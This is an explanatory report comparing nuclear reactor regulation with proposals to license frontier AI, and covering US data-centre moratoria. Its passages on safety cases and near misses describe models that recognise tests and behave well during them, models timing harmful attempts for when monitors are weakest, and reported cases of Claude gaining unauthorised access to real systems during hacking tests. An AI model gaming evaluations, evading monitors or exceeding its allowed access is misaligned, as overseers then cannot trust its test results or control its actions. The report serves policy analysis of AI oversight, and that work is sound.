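Under LNT, someone who received 100 millirem a year for 70 years would accumulate 0.07 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert adds 0.35 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer. This matches the NRC's figure, a rise from 20% to 20.35%. The added lifetime risk is about one in 1,100 at 25 millirem a year and about one in 9,500 at 3 millirem, the current target for radioactive waste water from a power plant.

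Few people would receive close to 25 millirem. The NRC assumes a hypothetical person living at the plant's fence, and expects real doses to stay far lower. NRC staff member David Garmon said at a public meeting that 25 millirem was a threshold for reporting releases and that plants would still have to monitor them down to zero. The meeting was reported by ASNT (2026), a professional society for industrial testing. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that he was not sure doses would stay low without pressure from the regulator.

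Ending ALARA could harm workers more than the public. A worker who received the limit of 5,000 millirem every year for forty years would accumulate 2 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert means a 10% added risk of death from cancer. The epidemiologist David Richardson puts the increase in cancer risk at 20%. Average doses are far below the limit, partly because of ALARA. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, told McDermott that without ALARA the country might need to adopt the lower international limit, an average of 2,000 millirem a year.

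The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is removing ambiguity and not lowering standards. He expects little change at existing plants but thinks designers of small reactors could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. His argument is a reasonable case for defining "reasonably achievable", perhaps with a cost per person-rem like the one in the 1975 rule. Katy Huff, a former head of the government's nuclear energy office, said she had expected the NRC to define the term instead of dropping the principle.

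### The AI Now Institute's criticism

Guerra and Khlaaf attacked the executive orders in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that the government is weakening nuclear safety to supply AI companies with electricity, and that this changes who benefits from the risk. In their view, people near a reactor used to accept a small danger in return for power for homes and businesses, but would now be accepting it for data centres whose benefits are unproven.

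There is good evidence that AI is part of the motive for loosening regulation. One of the May 2025 orders refers to a global race to dominate AI, and another directs the Energy Department to find sites for reactors that would power AI data centres. But Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with broad support before these orders, and reformers had made most of the same complaints for decades. A bad motive also would not make a rule unsafe. The report's argument about timing is more convincing. AI companies wanted between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Even very fast licensing would leave most of that demand unmet, so AI's power needs are a poor reason to rush.

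Guerra and Khlaaf also object to AI companies' plans to write licensing documents with language models. They expect the models to make mistakes that could have serious consequences. Better models and careful checking could reduce that risk, but Guerra and Khlaaf's stronger objection is that a company learns how its plant could fail by doing the analysis itself, so a document that nobody at the company fully understands defeats much of the purpose of preparing it.

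An order of February 2025 put the rules of formerly independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House review. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. These steps matter more in the long run than any single radiation rule, because commissioners who can be fired over a safety decision have a reason to avoid decisions the president would dislike. The NRC has still resisted on some points. It kept LNT against the president's stated view, and it did not adopt the higher dose limits that an Idaho National Laboratory report had recommended. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes that report.

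### Britain's review

Similar complaints arose in Britain, where in 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who had run the country's competition regulator, to examine nuclear regulation. In its final report that November, the taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants and made 47 recommendations. Several regulators had overlapping duties, and the taskforce wanted a single commission to make the final decisions.

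British law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle much like ALARA. Companies were taking excessive precautions to be sure of approval, so the taskforce wanted clearer guidance on when a risk is small enough to leave alone. It did not propose abolishing the principle. Guerra and Khlaaf had argued that regulators should deal with such problems by changing how they apply standards, without weakening the standards.

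Much of the taskforce's evidence came from Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building two reactors of the same basic design as Flamanville 3. EDF says British rules forced it to make 7,000 changes to the design and use 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. But EDF has an interest in blaming regulators for a project that is years late and billions of pounds over budget. The taskforce also criticised environmental requirements, including fish protection that it said would cost about £700 million. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days, but many need new legislation, and companies had already chosen the designs for Britain's next large reactors.

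## Proposals to license advanced AI as reactors are licensed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that he has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. But *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* (Röhrlich) says the precedent he named at the hearing was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does not license reactors.

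Under a licensing law, an AI developer would have to convince a regulator to let it release a model, as a utility must convince the NRC to let it start a plant. In the United States and Europe, developers can now generally release a model first and answer for any harm later.

### Schemes for approval in advance

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report on nuclear deregulation, argued in *Time* in October 2023 that companies that compare AI to nuclear technology should accept nuclear-style regulation. Under such regulation, developers would have to prove their systems safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set limits for certain risks and that developers show they are staying below them. The evidence would cover both the model and the company, including the company's information security, safety culture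 and emergency plans.

In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) call for a single expert agency for AI, as in aviation and nuclear power. The agency would license models, require companies to disclose their training data, and be able to intervene quickly. They see this partly as a way to contain today's opaque models while researchers look for designs they can prove safe.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a scheme in stages. A company would first tell the government about any very large training run it planned. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval. Most steps in licensing a reactor have rough counterparts in this scheme.

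| Reactor | Belfield's scheme for AI |
|---|---|
| Construction permit | Risk assessment, and later approval, before training |
| Inspections during construction | Usage reports and audits of large data centres |
| Guards and barriers at the site | Protection of the trained model against theft |
| Operating licence | Approval before release, based on independent tests |

Auditors could check a data centre by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for a training run that the company had not declared. Governments could enforce the scheme by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

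The scheme also shares a weakness of the two-step reactor licence. By the time a regulator decides whether a company may release a model, the company has already spent the money to train it. Regulators would also have less information at the early review than they have when reviewing a reactor's preliminary design because, as Belfield concedes, people often learn what a model can do only after training it.

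Few researchers have studied domestic nuclear safety regulation for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, most of them about weapons, rivalry between states or international agreements. Its section on domestic safety regulation cites only about seven, including Trout's proposal on insurance. The review may somewhat understate the share of work on this subject, because its listed search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about reactor safety. Hatz finds that these researchers are quite optimistic that AI regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power and other industries. Few of them discuss the cost overruns and cancelled plants that dominate the history of American reactors.

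### The IAEA's inspectors and its safety advice

Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, and fewer that cite anything about power-plant safety. The agency has two jobs, which proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often conflate. Its safeguards inspectors measure and count uranium and plutonium to check whether a country has diverted any to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these inspections. The agency's other job is reactor safety, for which it publishes standards but reviews plants only when invited.

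A safeguards inspector can therefore account for all the fuel at a plant whose emergency cooling does not work. An AI agency modelled on IAEA safeguards could count chips and look for secret training runs, but would learn little about whether a declared model was safe. An agency modelled on the IAEA's safety work could advise on model safety, but governments would not have to follow its advice. Belfield's proposed international agency would monitor whether countries regulated their own developers properly, which goes further than the IAEA does for reactors.

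Most critics of the comparison focus on the inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an ingredient that a few countries can keep from everyone else. The nearest thing is advanced chips, which smugglers have taken to China in large numbers. Belfield replies that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

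Even if the critics are right about chips, the commentary is a poor argument against licensing, because it recommends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a better model, and the FDA makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

### Deciding what needs a licence

A reactor licence covers one plant at one site, and building a power reactor is always deliberate. AI regulators would need another way to define which activity requires a licence. Most proposals set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Belfield gives 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 for its GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover models trained with at least five times as much computation as GPT-4. Only a handful of companies can afford such training runs, so the rule would not affect universities and small firms.

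Computation is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger, and progress in algorithms weakens it. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much computation to reach the same level of ability. After three years, a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would need

10^26 / 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a fifth of what GPT-4 took. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest models. That makes sense if the danger comes from new abilities. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold would have to fall, and the regulator would have to license more and more developers. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the scheme. A defender can still argue that new abilities usually appear in the largest models, so licensing those would give a government some warning before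 the abilities spread.

A reactor's purpose is also clear, whereas the same AI model can write marketing emails or disinformation. Klyman and Piliero argue that civilian reactors can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, such as enriching uranium to weapons grade, but that nothing similar separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that most disputes over nuclear proliferation were about where to draw that line, and that governments had to negotiate it. This is a fair answer for an international treaty, but it helps a licensing agency less, because an agency that approves a drug or a reactor knows its intended use, and one that licenses an AI model may not.

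Regulators could license a model for some uses and require more evidence for others. But this works only while the company controls access. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them. The NRC stopped the Peach Bottom reactors by ordering the plant to close, but no such order could stop a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove such a model's safeguards by training it further.

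Defenders of licensing draw the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can recall a model, the decision before release matters more than it does for a reactor. They are right about models that companies plan to publish openly. Theft is a harder problem because it can happen before release, so a licence would have to cover security from the start of training. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees.

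Licensing would also have to keep up with frequent changes. Belfield expects each leading company to train a new frontier model once or twice a year. President Trump's accelerated schedule for the NRC still allows 18 months to license a reactor. At that pace, a developer finishing a model every six months would have three more ready before it could use the first. Regulators could instead certify a company's methods and then examine only what had changed, and the NRC already lets companies reuse certified designs. But the builders at Vogtle needed well over a hundred licence amendments for a design that was supposed to be settled. An AI developer may also not know which change in training altered a model's behaviour.

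### Safety cases without a theory of failure

Belfield wants developers to submit a safety case, as do Wasil and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a reactor, everyone agrees that the main thing to prevent is a release of radioactive material. Engineers also have a theory of how a release would happen. They can calculate how much decay heat the core gives off an hour after shutdown and how hot the cladding can get before it shatters. A reviewer can then check each step of the argument against physics or an experiment.

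AI developers do not agree on a single hazard. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. That gives a regulator a threshold, but the causes could range from a terrorist's use of the model to the model's own actions.

The bigger gap is in the theory of failure. Engineers specify what a valve should do, but nobody specifies how a large AI model will respond to each request. The model learns its responses from data, and Judge and colleagues argue that regulators therefore cannot analyse or audit it directly against a rule. They hope for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will behave as specified, but nobody can yet produce one for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

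Developers instead rely on tests that put a model in an invented situation to see whether it deceives its users or resists being shut down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies attributing human-like motives to models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. Weak studies could lead a regulator to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

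Defenders of licensing can fairly point out that the AEC licensed dozens of large plants before anyone had tested emergency cooling on a realistic scale. Demands for proof at the 1972–73 hearings exposed a gap in engineers' knowledge, and larger tests later filled much of it. Requiring AI companies to write safety cases could likewise push them to produce better evidence. But the AEC was lucky that the cooling worked. An AI regulator that copied the AEC would approve models now in the hope that later research would justify the decision.

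A safety case is easier to make when a company can argue that its model is too weak to cause a disaster. The company does not need to understand why the model behaves as it does, and reviewers can test the claim by trying hard to get the model to do dangerous tasks. The argument fails once models become capable enough to cause a disaster.

Deliberate misuse makes every case harder than accidental failure does, because attackers look for whatever the analysts missed. Nuclear regulators have faced this problem too, and the NRC manages it by specifying the attack. It requires plants to have guards who can defeat an armed attack of a defined size, and since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to allow for an airliner crash. An AI regulator could similarly require that a model resist a skilled person who spends, say, a thousand hours trying to get around its safeguards, although a million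 ordinary users might still find a way that one expert did not.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the closest thing to a public safety case for current frontier models. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the report is 186 pages long and that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

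One of the main argument's eight numbered claims is that severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The company supports this with four lines of evidence, which cover earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Taken alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

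Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose that each line of evidence would look reassuring one time in four even if the model were dangerous. All four would then mislead the company only one time in 256:

(1/4)^4 = 1/256

But if a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, that one ability could make several kinds of evidence unreliable at once, and the true chance could be much closer to one in four. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. The same problem arose at Browns Ferry, where one cable fire disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up.

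METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

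A reactor applicant with that assessment would not get a licence. When the NRC found Westinghouse's first analysis of its new shield building inadequate, the company had to improve it before the agency would certify the design. METR could only publish an opinion, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

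METR has also questioned Anthropic's case on a separate danger, that AI could accelerate AI research beyond what people can manage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on a report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. On the August version, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report, whereas a utility needs the NRC's approval to change a limit in its licence.

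Anthropic's safety policy once came closer to the burden of proof that reactor licensing places on applicants. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the policy's third version dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The dispute is a good argument for putting such a commitment into law, since a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

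### Failure rates and near misses

Probabilistic risk assessment needs a failure rate for each part of a system. In one respect AI is easier to study than a reactor, because testers can run a model millions of times and nobody can melt a thousand cores. If a model would fail one time in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in three million trials is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

Three million trials without a failure would therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a model that did 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which might not hold for a model that recognises tests.

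Analysts could draw an event tree for AI like the ones in WASH-1400. In one sequence, a model attempts something harmful, a monitoring system misses it, and the barriers around the model fail to stop it. Companies can estimate the probabilities of the later steps by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch, but they have no good way to estimate how often a model would make the attempt. The probabilities may also depend on each other, because a capable model could make its attempt when the monitors were weakest. And every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them, much as the corrosion cracks at Civaux turned up in other French reactors of the same design.

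Wellock considered WASH-1400's list of likely accidents more valuable than its overall risk estimates, and the same could be true for AI. Working through a fault tree might reveal a barrier that everyone had assumed was there without checking. A regulator should not license a model on the basis of an estimated accident probability of one in a million.

Records of near misses could improve these estimates, if companies can find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

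Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, which dated from January, in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The same August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's filters for chemical and biological misuse.

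A stuck valve or an unplanned shutdown at a reactor is hard to miss, but there is no sign that anyone noticed these AI incidents at the time. A rule requiring companies to report them would have achieved nothing until someone looked. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, suggests deciding in advance which events count as incidents. A regulator could also require companies to search for them. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers can keep a complete record of what a model did and reread it when they learn what to look for.

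Good records would not be enough. The operators at Davis-Besse diagnosed their stuck valve in 1977, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. An agency would need to collect reports from all AI companies and have the power to make them respond to one another's reports. A licence that applied only to the sale of a model would also not have covered the four incidents, because they happened before or outside normal release.

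### Finding independent experts

The NRC took over nearly all its first staff from the AEC, and it could consult government laboratories whose scientists had already challenged the AEC's rules. A new AI agency would have to draw most of its experts from the companies it regulated or from the few organisations that work with them.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The following month six METR staff began using the company's internal tools, with nearly the same access as its own risk team, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, but it has the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)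 states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, it shares a building with employees of AI labs, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot end its supervisors' access. The others would also apply to a public agency, at least at first, but the NRC's history suggests that a regulator can start with borrowed staff and still order reactors to shut down.

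Public bodies have begun to build some expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and reported an incident of its own while testing one of Anthropic's. Stein and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that private auditors check companies' management and security under public supervision, while government staff run the tests most important for safety. This would require fewer government experts than the NRC has, but still enough to notice auditors' mistakes.

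### What the law required in 2026

In 2026, the strictest rules for frontier models in Europe and the United States were the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both require companies to manage and disclose risks, but neither requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model.

| | American reactor | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every power reactor | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
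| Before running or release | The NRC must approve | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model and reduces serious risks | The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Serious incidents | Report a declared emergency within an hour | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main sanctions | Fines, shutdown or loss of licence | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

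The European law comes closer to nuclear regulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the market. But the company is allowed to start selling the model before any of this happens. An order to withdraw it would also do little about weights people had already downloaded.

California relies more on what companies promise. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California's law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Wasil and colleagues would have a regulator decide. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter,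 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but does not take effect until January 2027.

Congress could replace many of these state rules. In 2026 Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden much state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Under reactor law, the applicant must prove that a plant is safe, so the NRC can stop it from opening without proving that it is dangerous. A federal AI law that put the burden of proof on the government would be less like nuclear licensing than it might appear, even if it created an agency and required permits.

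Supporters of licensing still have reason to value the current disclosure laws. A licensing agency would need years of incident reports and test results to set sensible limits, and the AEC had too little of either when it began approving large reactors. The disclosure laws could supply some of that evidence if regulators can check what companies send them.

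## Whether regulation could slow AI as it is said to have slowed reactors

Safety rules can slow an industry even if nobody designs them to. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger uses nuclear power to show how much they can slow it. He collected cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. His main conclusion is that technological development is not inevitable, because political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology.

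Italy is one of Heninger's clearest examples. The government elected in 2008 called the country's earlier rejection of nuclear power a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, or about €1.8 billion a year by his calculation. It began planning new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum after the Fukushima accident. The €50 billion is a politician's figure, but Italians heard this very large estimate from their own government and still turned nuclear power down again.

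Heninger thinks AI development could stall as reactor construction did. American companies started and finished almost no reactors in the 45 years after 1978, yet other industries kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that reactor construction would nearly stop might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Rules on AI might similarly build up until the most advanced work was no longer profitable, while life went on much as before.

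The United States fits Heninger's idea of a resisted temptation less well than Italy or Germany, which closed working plants. By 1975, weak demand and scarce money had already discouraged American utilities from building new reactors, so there was little temptation to resist. It is easier for a society to give up a technology when the companies that would build it have already lost interest.

### The $16 billion estimate

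Heninger also estimated what the United States lost. He assumed that under better regulation reactors could have supplied another 20% of the country's electricity, at $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal:

4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. He then added deaths from air pollution, at 25 per million megawatt-hours for coal and 3 for gas, and climate damage at $51 per ton of carbon dioxide. The middle row below averages his results for the two fuels.

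| Fuel that reactors replace | Direct saving per year | Deaths avoided per year | Climate damage avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | About 20,000 | About $30 billion |
| Half coal, half gas | $8 billion | About 11,000 | About $25 billion |
| Gas | Close to zero | About 2,000 | About $20 billion |

The savings depend heavily on which fuel reactors would have replaced. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so by 2022 reactors would have had to replace every coal plant to save the full $16 billion. The coal row is more realistic for earlier decades.

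The $20 is also uncertain. It comes partly from Devanney, who put reactors at $30 and coal at $50. Heninger checked this against an estimate of $150 per megawatt-hour for new American reactors, 80% of it for construction. If construction cost a quarter as much, as it reportedly does in South Korea, the total would be

$150 × 0.2 + ($150 × 0.8) / 4 = $60

This compares with $70 to $160 for coal and $40 to $70 for gas. But nobody has independently verified the Korean costs. If better rules had only halved construction costs, reactors would have produced power at $90, well above gas and possibly above coal. The calculation also attributes the whole cost difference between the two countries to regulation, although American management and unfinished designs raised costs too.

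The direct saving could therefore be close to zero. The estimate of deaths, which Americans accepted without a vote, is more robust because coal supplied so much of the country's power for so long, and even the gas row includes about 2,000 deaths a year.

### The same history as a warning

Some writers use this history to argue against restricting AI. In *The axis of US decline*, Pethokoukis (2026) complains that the same activists now oppose nuclear power, AI and data centres. He asks readers to imagine that the United States had built the 1,000 reactors the AEC once expected by 2000.

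Those 1,000 reactors would have had too few customers. At 1,000 megawatts each, running 90% of the time, they would have produced about 7.9 billion megawatt-hours a year, nearly twice what the United States uses now.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames regulation for a ninefold rise in reactor costs and says the United States gave up its nuclear lead to China. Adjusted for inflation, the rise was less than half that, and not all of it came from regulation.

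The warning is more convincing when it concerns benefits that people never see. Nobody could name the people who died because a coal plant ran in place of a reactor, or the patients who would have taken a drug that AI never discovered. If AI turns out to be as useful as its developers expect, slowing it would cost far more than $16 billion a year. But systems that powerful could also do more damage than a reactor, so the size of the benefits does not settle the argument.

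### Whether a long pause could hold

The United States stopped building reactors without France or South Korea having to stop too, but a pause meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to cover every country able to build the most capable models. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that governments would agree to such a pause, because each could gain money and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. Belrose expects that if only some Western countries paused, their least cautious researchers would work remotely for laboratories elsewhere, and illegal laboratories at home would rent computers abroad.

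Belrose also thinks a successful global pause would be dangerous, because an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, whom Belrose cites, expects enforcement to become more intrusive with time. As chips and training methods improve, small companies and eventually individuals can do work that once took a large data centre, so the authorities have to watch more and more people.

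Barnett also worries that a short pause could become a long one. Germany's moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a permanent phase-out. A pause could fail and still be impossible to end, if the countries that obeyed it kept extending it while others carried on.

Heninger replies that governments would not need to watch everyone, because they could control the advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies can make, and that progress in training methods would slow once money and talent moved to other fields. This is plausible for ten or twenty years but harder to believe for a century, because ordinary computers might eventually do what only the best chips can do now.

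The nuclear record mainly supports the weaker claim that one country can halt a technology within its own borders. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is likewise more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though not very hopeful about either. Since many of the leading AI companies are American, U.S. rules alone could slow the most advanced work for about as long as foreign developers needed to catch up.

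### How the economics compare

Another objection to the comparison is that AI pays back much sooner than a reactor. A utility that started a reactor in 1974 typically waited eleven years to sell any power from it. An AI company can train a model and start selling it within a year. Politicians therefore see the benefits before the next election, and millions of users may object if a regulator takes the product away.

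| Condition | American reactors in the 1970s | Frontier AI models | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before revenue | The whole plant | A training run, while older models keep earning | Buildings, chips and power supply |
| Time to build | Often 9 to 11 years | Months | Shorter than a reactor, if power is available |
| Demand | Far below forecasts | Growing fast | Growing fast |
| Close substitutes | Coal plants | Older models and human workers | Data centres elsewhere |
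| Local consent | Often decisive | Not needed | Needed |
| Moving abroad | Impossible for a local utility | Fairly easy for staff and model weights | Possible for new projects |
| Rivalry between states | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Demand is probably the most important difference between AI and reactors. A utility that no longer needed a reactor had little reason to fight for a licence, and might welcome a delay. AI companies want more computing power than they can get. Pethokoukis cites a bank's estimate that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12% by 2028. But expectations of growth could also prove wrong for AI, since utilities were just as confident in 1973.

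AI companies are also spending far ahead of their revenue. Goldman Sachs expects Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest a combined $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030, an average of almost $900 billion a year. If investors came to doubt that customers would pay enough to cover this spending, construction could fall sharply even without new regulation. Any stricter rules introduced around the same time would then look like the cause, as they do in some accounts of the 1970s reactor slowdown.

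A slow regulator could do a lot of harm to an AI company that has already bought its chips, even if the company's investments pay back quickly, because chips soon become outdated. Belrose reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, after chips have sat idle for two years, the same money buys new ones that do 1.7 times as much (2^(2/2.5) = 1.74). A reactor that opens two years late costs its owner interest and revenue, but it can still run for decades.

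Reactors and AI both have substitutes, but those for AI may give less protection to a country that holds back. Americans without new reactors got the same electricity from coal and gas. A country without the newest AI could keep using older models and human workers, which is why Heninger expects life to go on normally. But its companies might lose business to foreign competitors with better AI. French utilities could not take customers from American ones because they could not sell electricity across the Atlantic.

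Rivalry between governments also makes AI harder to slow. Cold War rivalry helped start the American reactor programme but did not prevent its slowdown in the 1970s, when a foreign lead in reactors posed no threat. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and that argument will stay strong as long as governments expect AI to affect military power.

### Data centres and local opposition

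Data centres resemble reactors much more than AI models do. Each occupies a particular site, needs a large grid connection, and depends on permits that local officials can withhold. Opposition to data centres spread quickly in 2026.

In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new large data centres, for up to a year while regulators write rules on electricity, water and other effects. Maine's legislature had passed a similar measure, according to News 12's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), but Maine's governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed.

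Cities and counties went further than the states. By August, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Local governments in California had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (CalMatters, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). By November 4, voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures and supported tighter controls in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

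Most of these measures are temporary. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 council vote, and the council then approved a 135-day pause by 7–5. Officials usually say they need time to write standards for noise, water and electricity. A company can meet such standards if it spends enough, but the owner of the Shoreham reactor had no way to resolve Suffolk County's objection that people could not evacuate Long Island safely.

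Developers can also build elsewhere, because a data centre can serve users in another state, whereas a utility had to build near its customers. New York had not attracted the largest data centres before its moratorium, and Boise, Idaho, banned very large ones when it had no applications for any. Maine's veto came where a town stood to lose an actual project. The early bans may therefore have stopped less construction than one would expect from their number. But Aton points out that companies now have to deal with hundreds of local governments and many different rules, which adds time and expense even where officials eventually approve a project.

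A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Some House Democrats called for its passage two weeks after their party won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill sets no end date, so the moratorium would continue if Congress could not agree on a safety law.

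Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, also called for a moratorium in November. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan calls a national halt blunt and costly, and says developers should instead pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. The House had already passed a milder bill by a large margin. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reported that a Senate Democrat blocked the bill in September for not going far enough.

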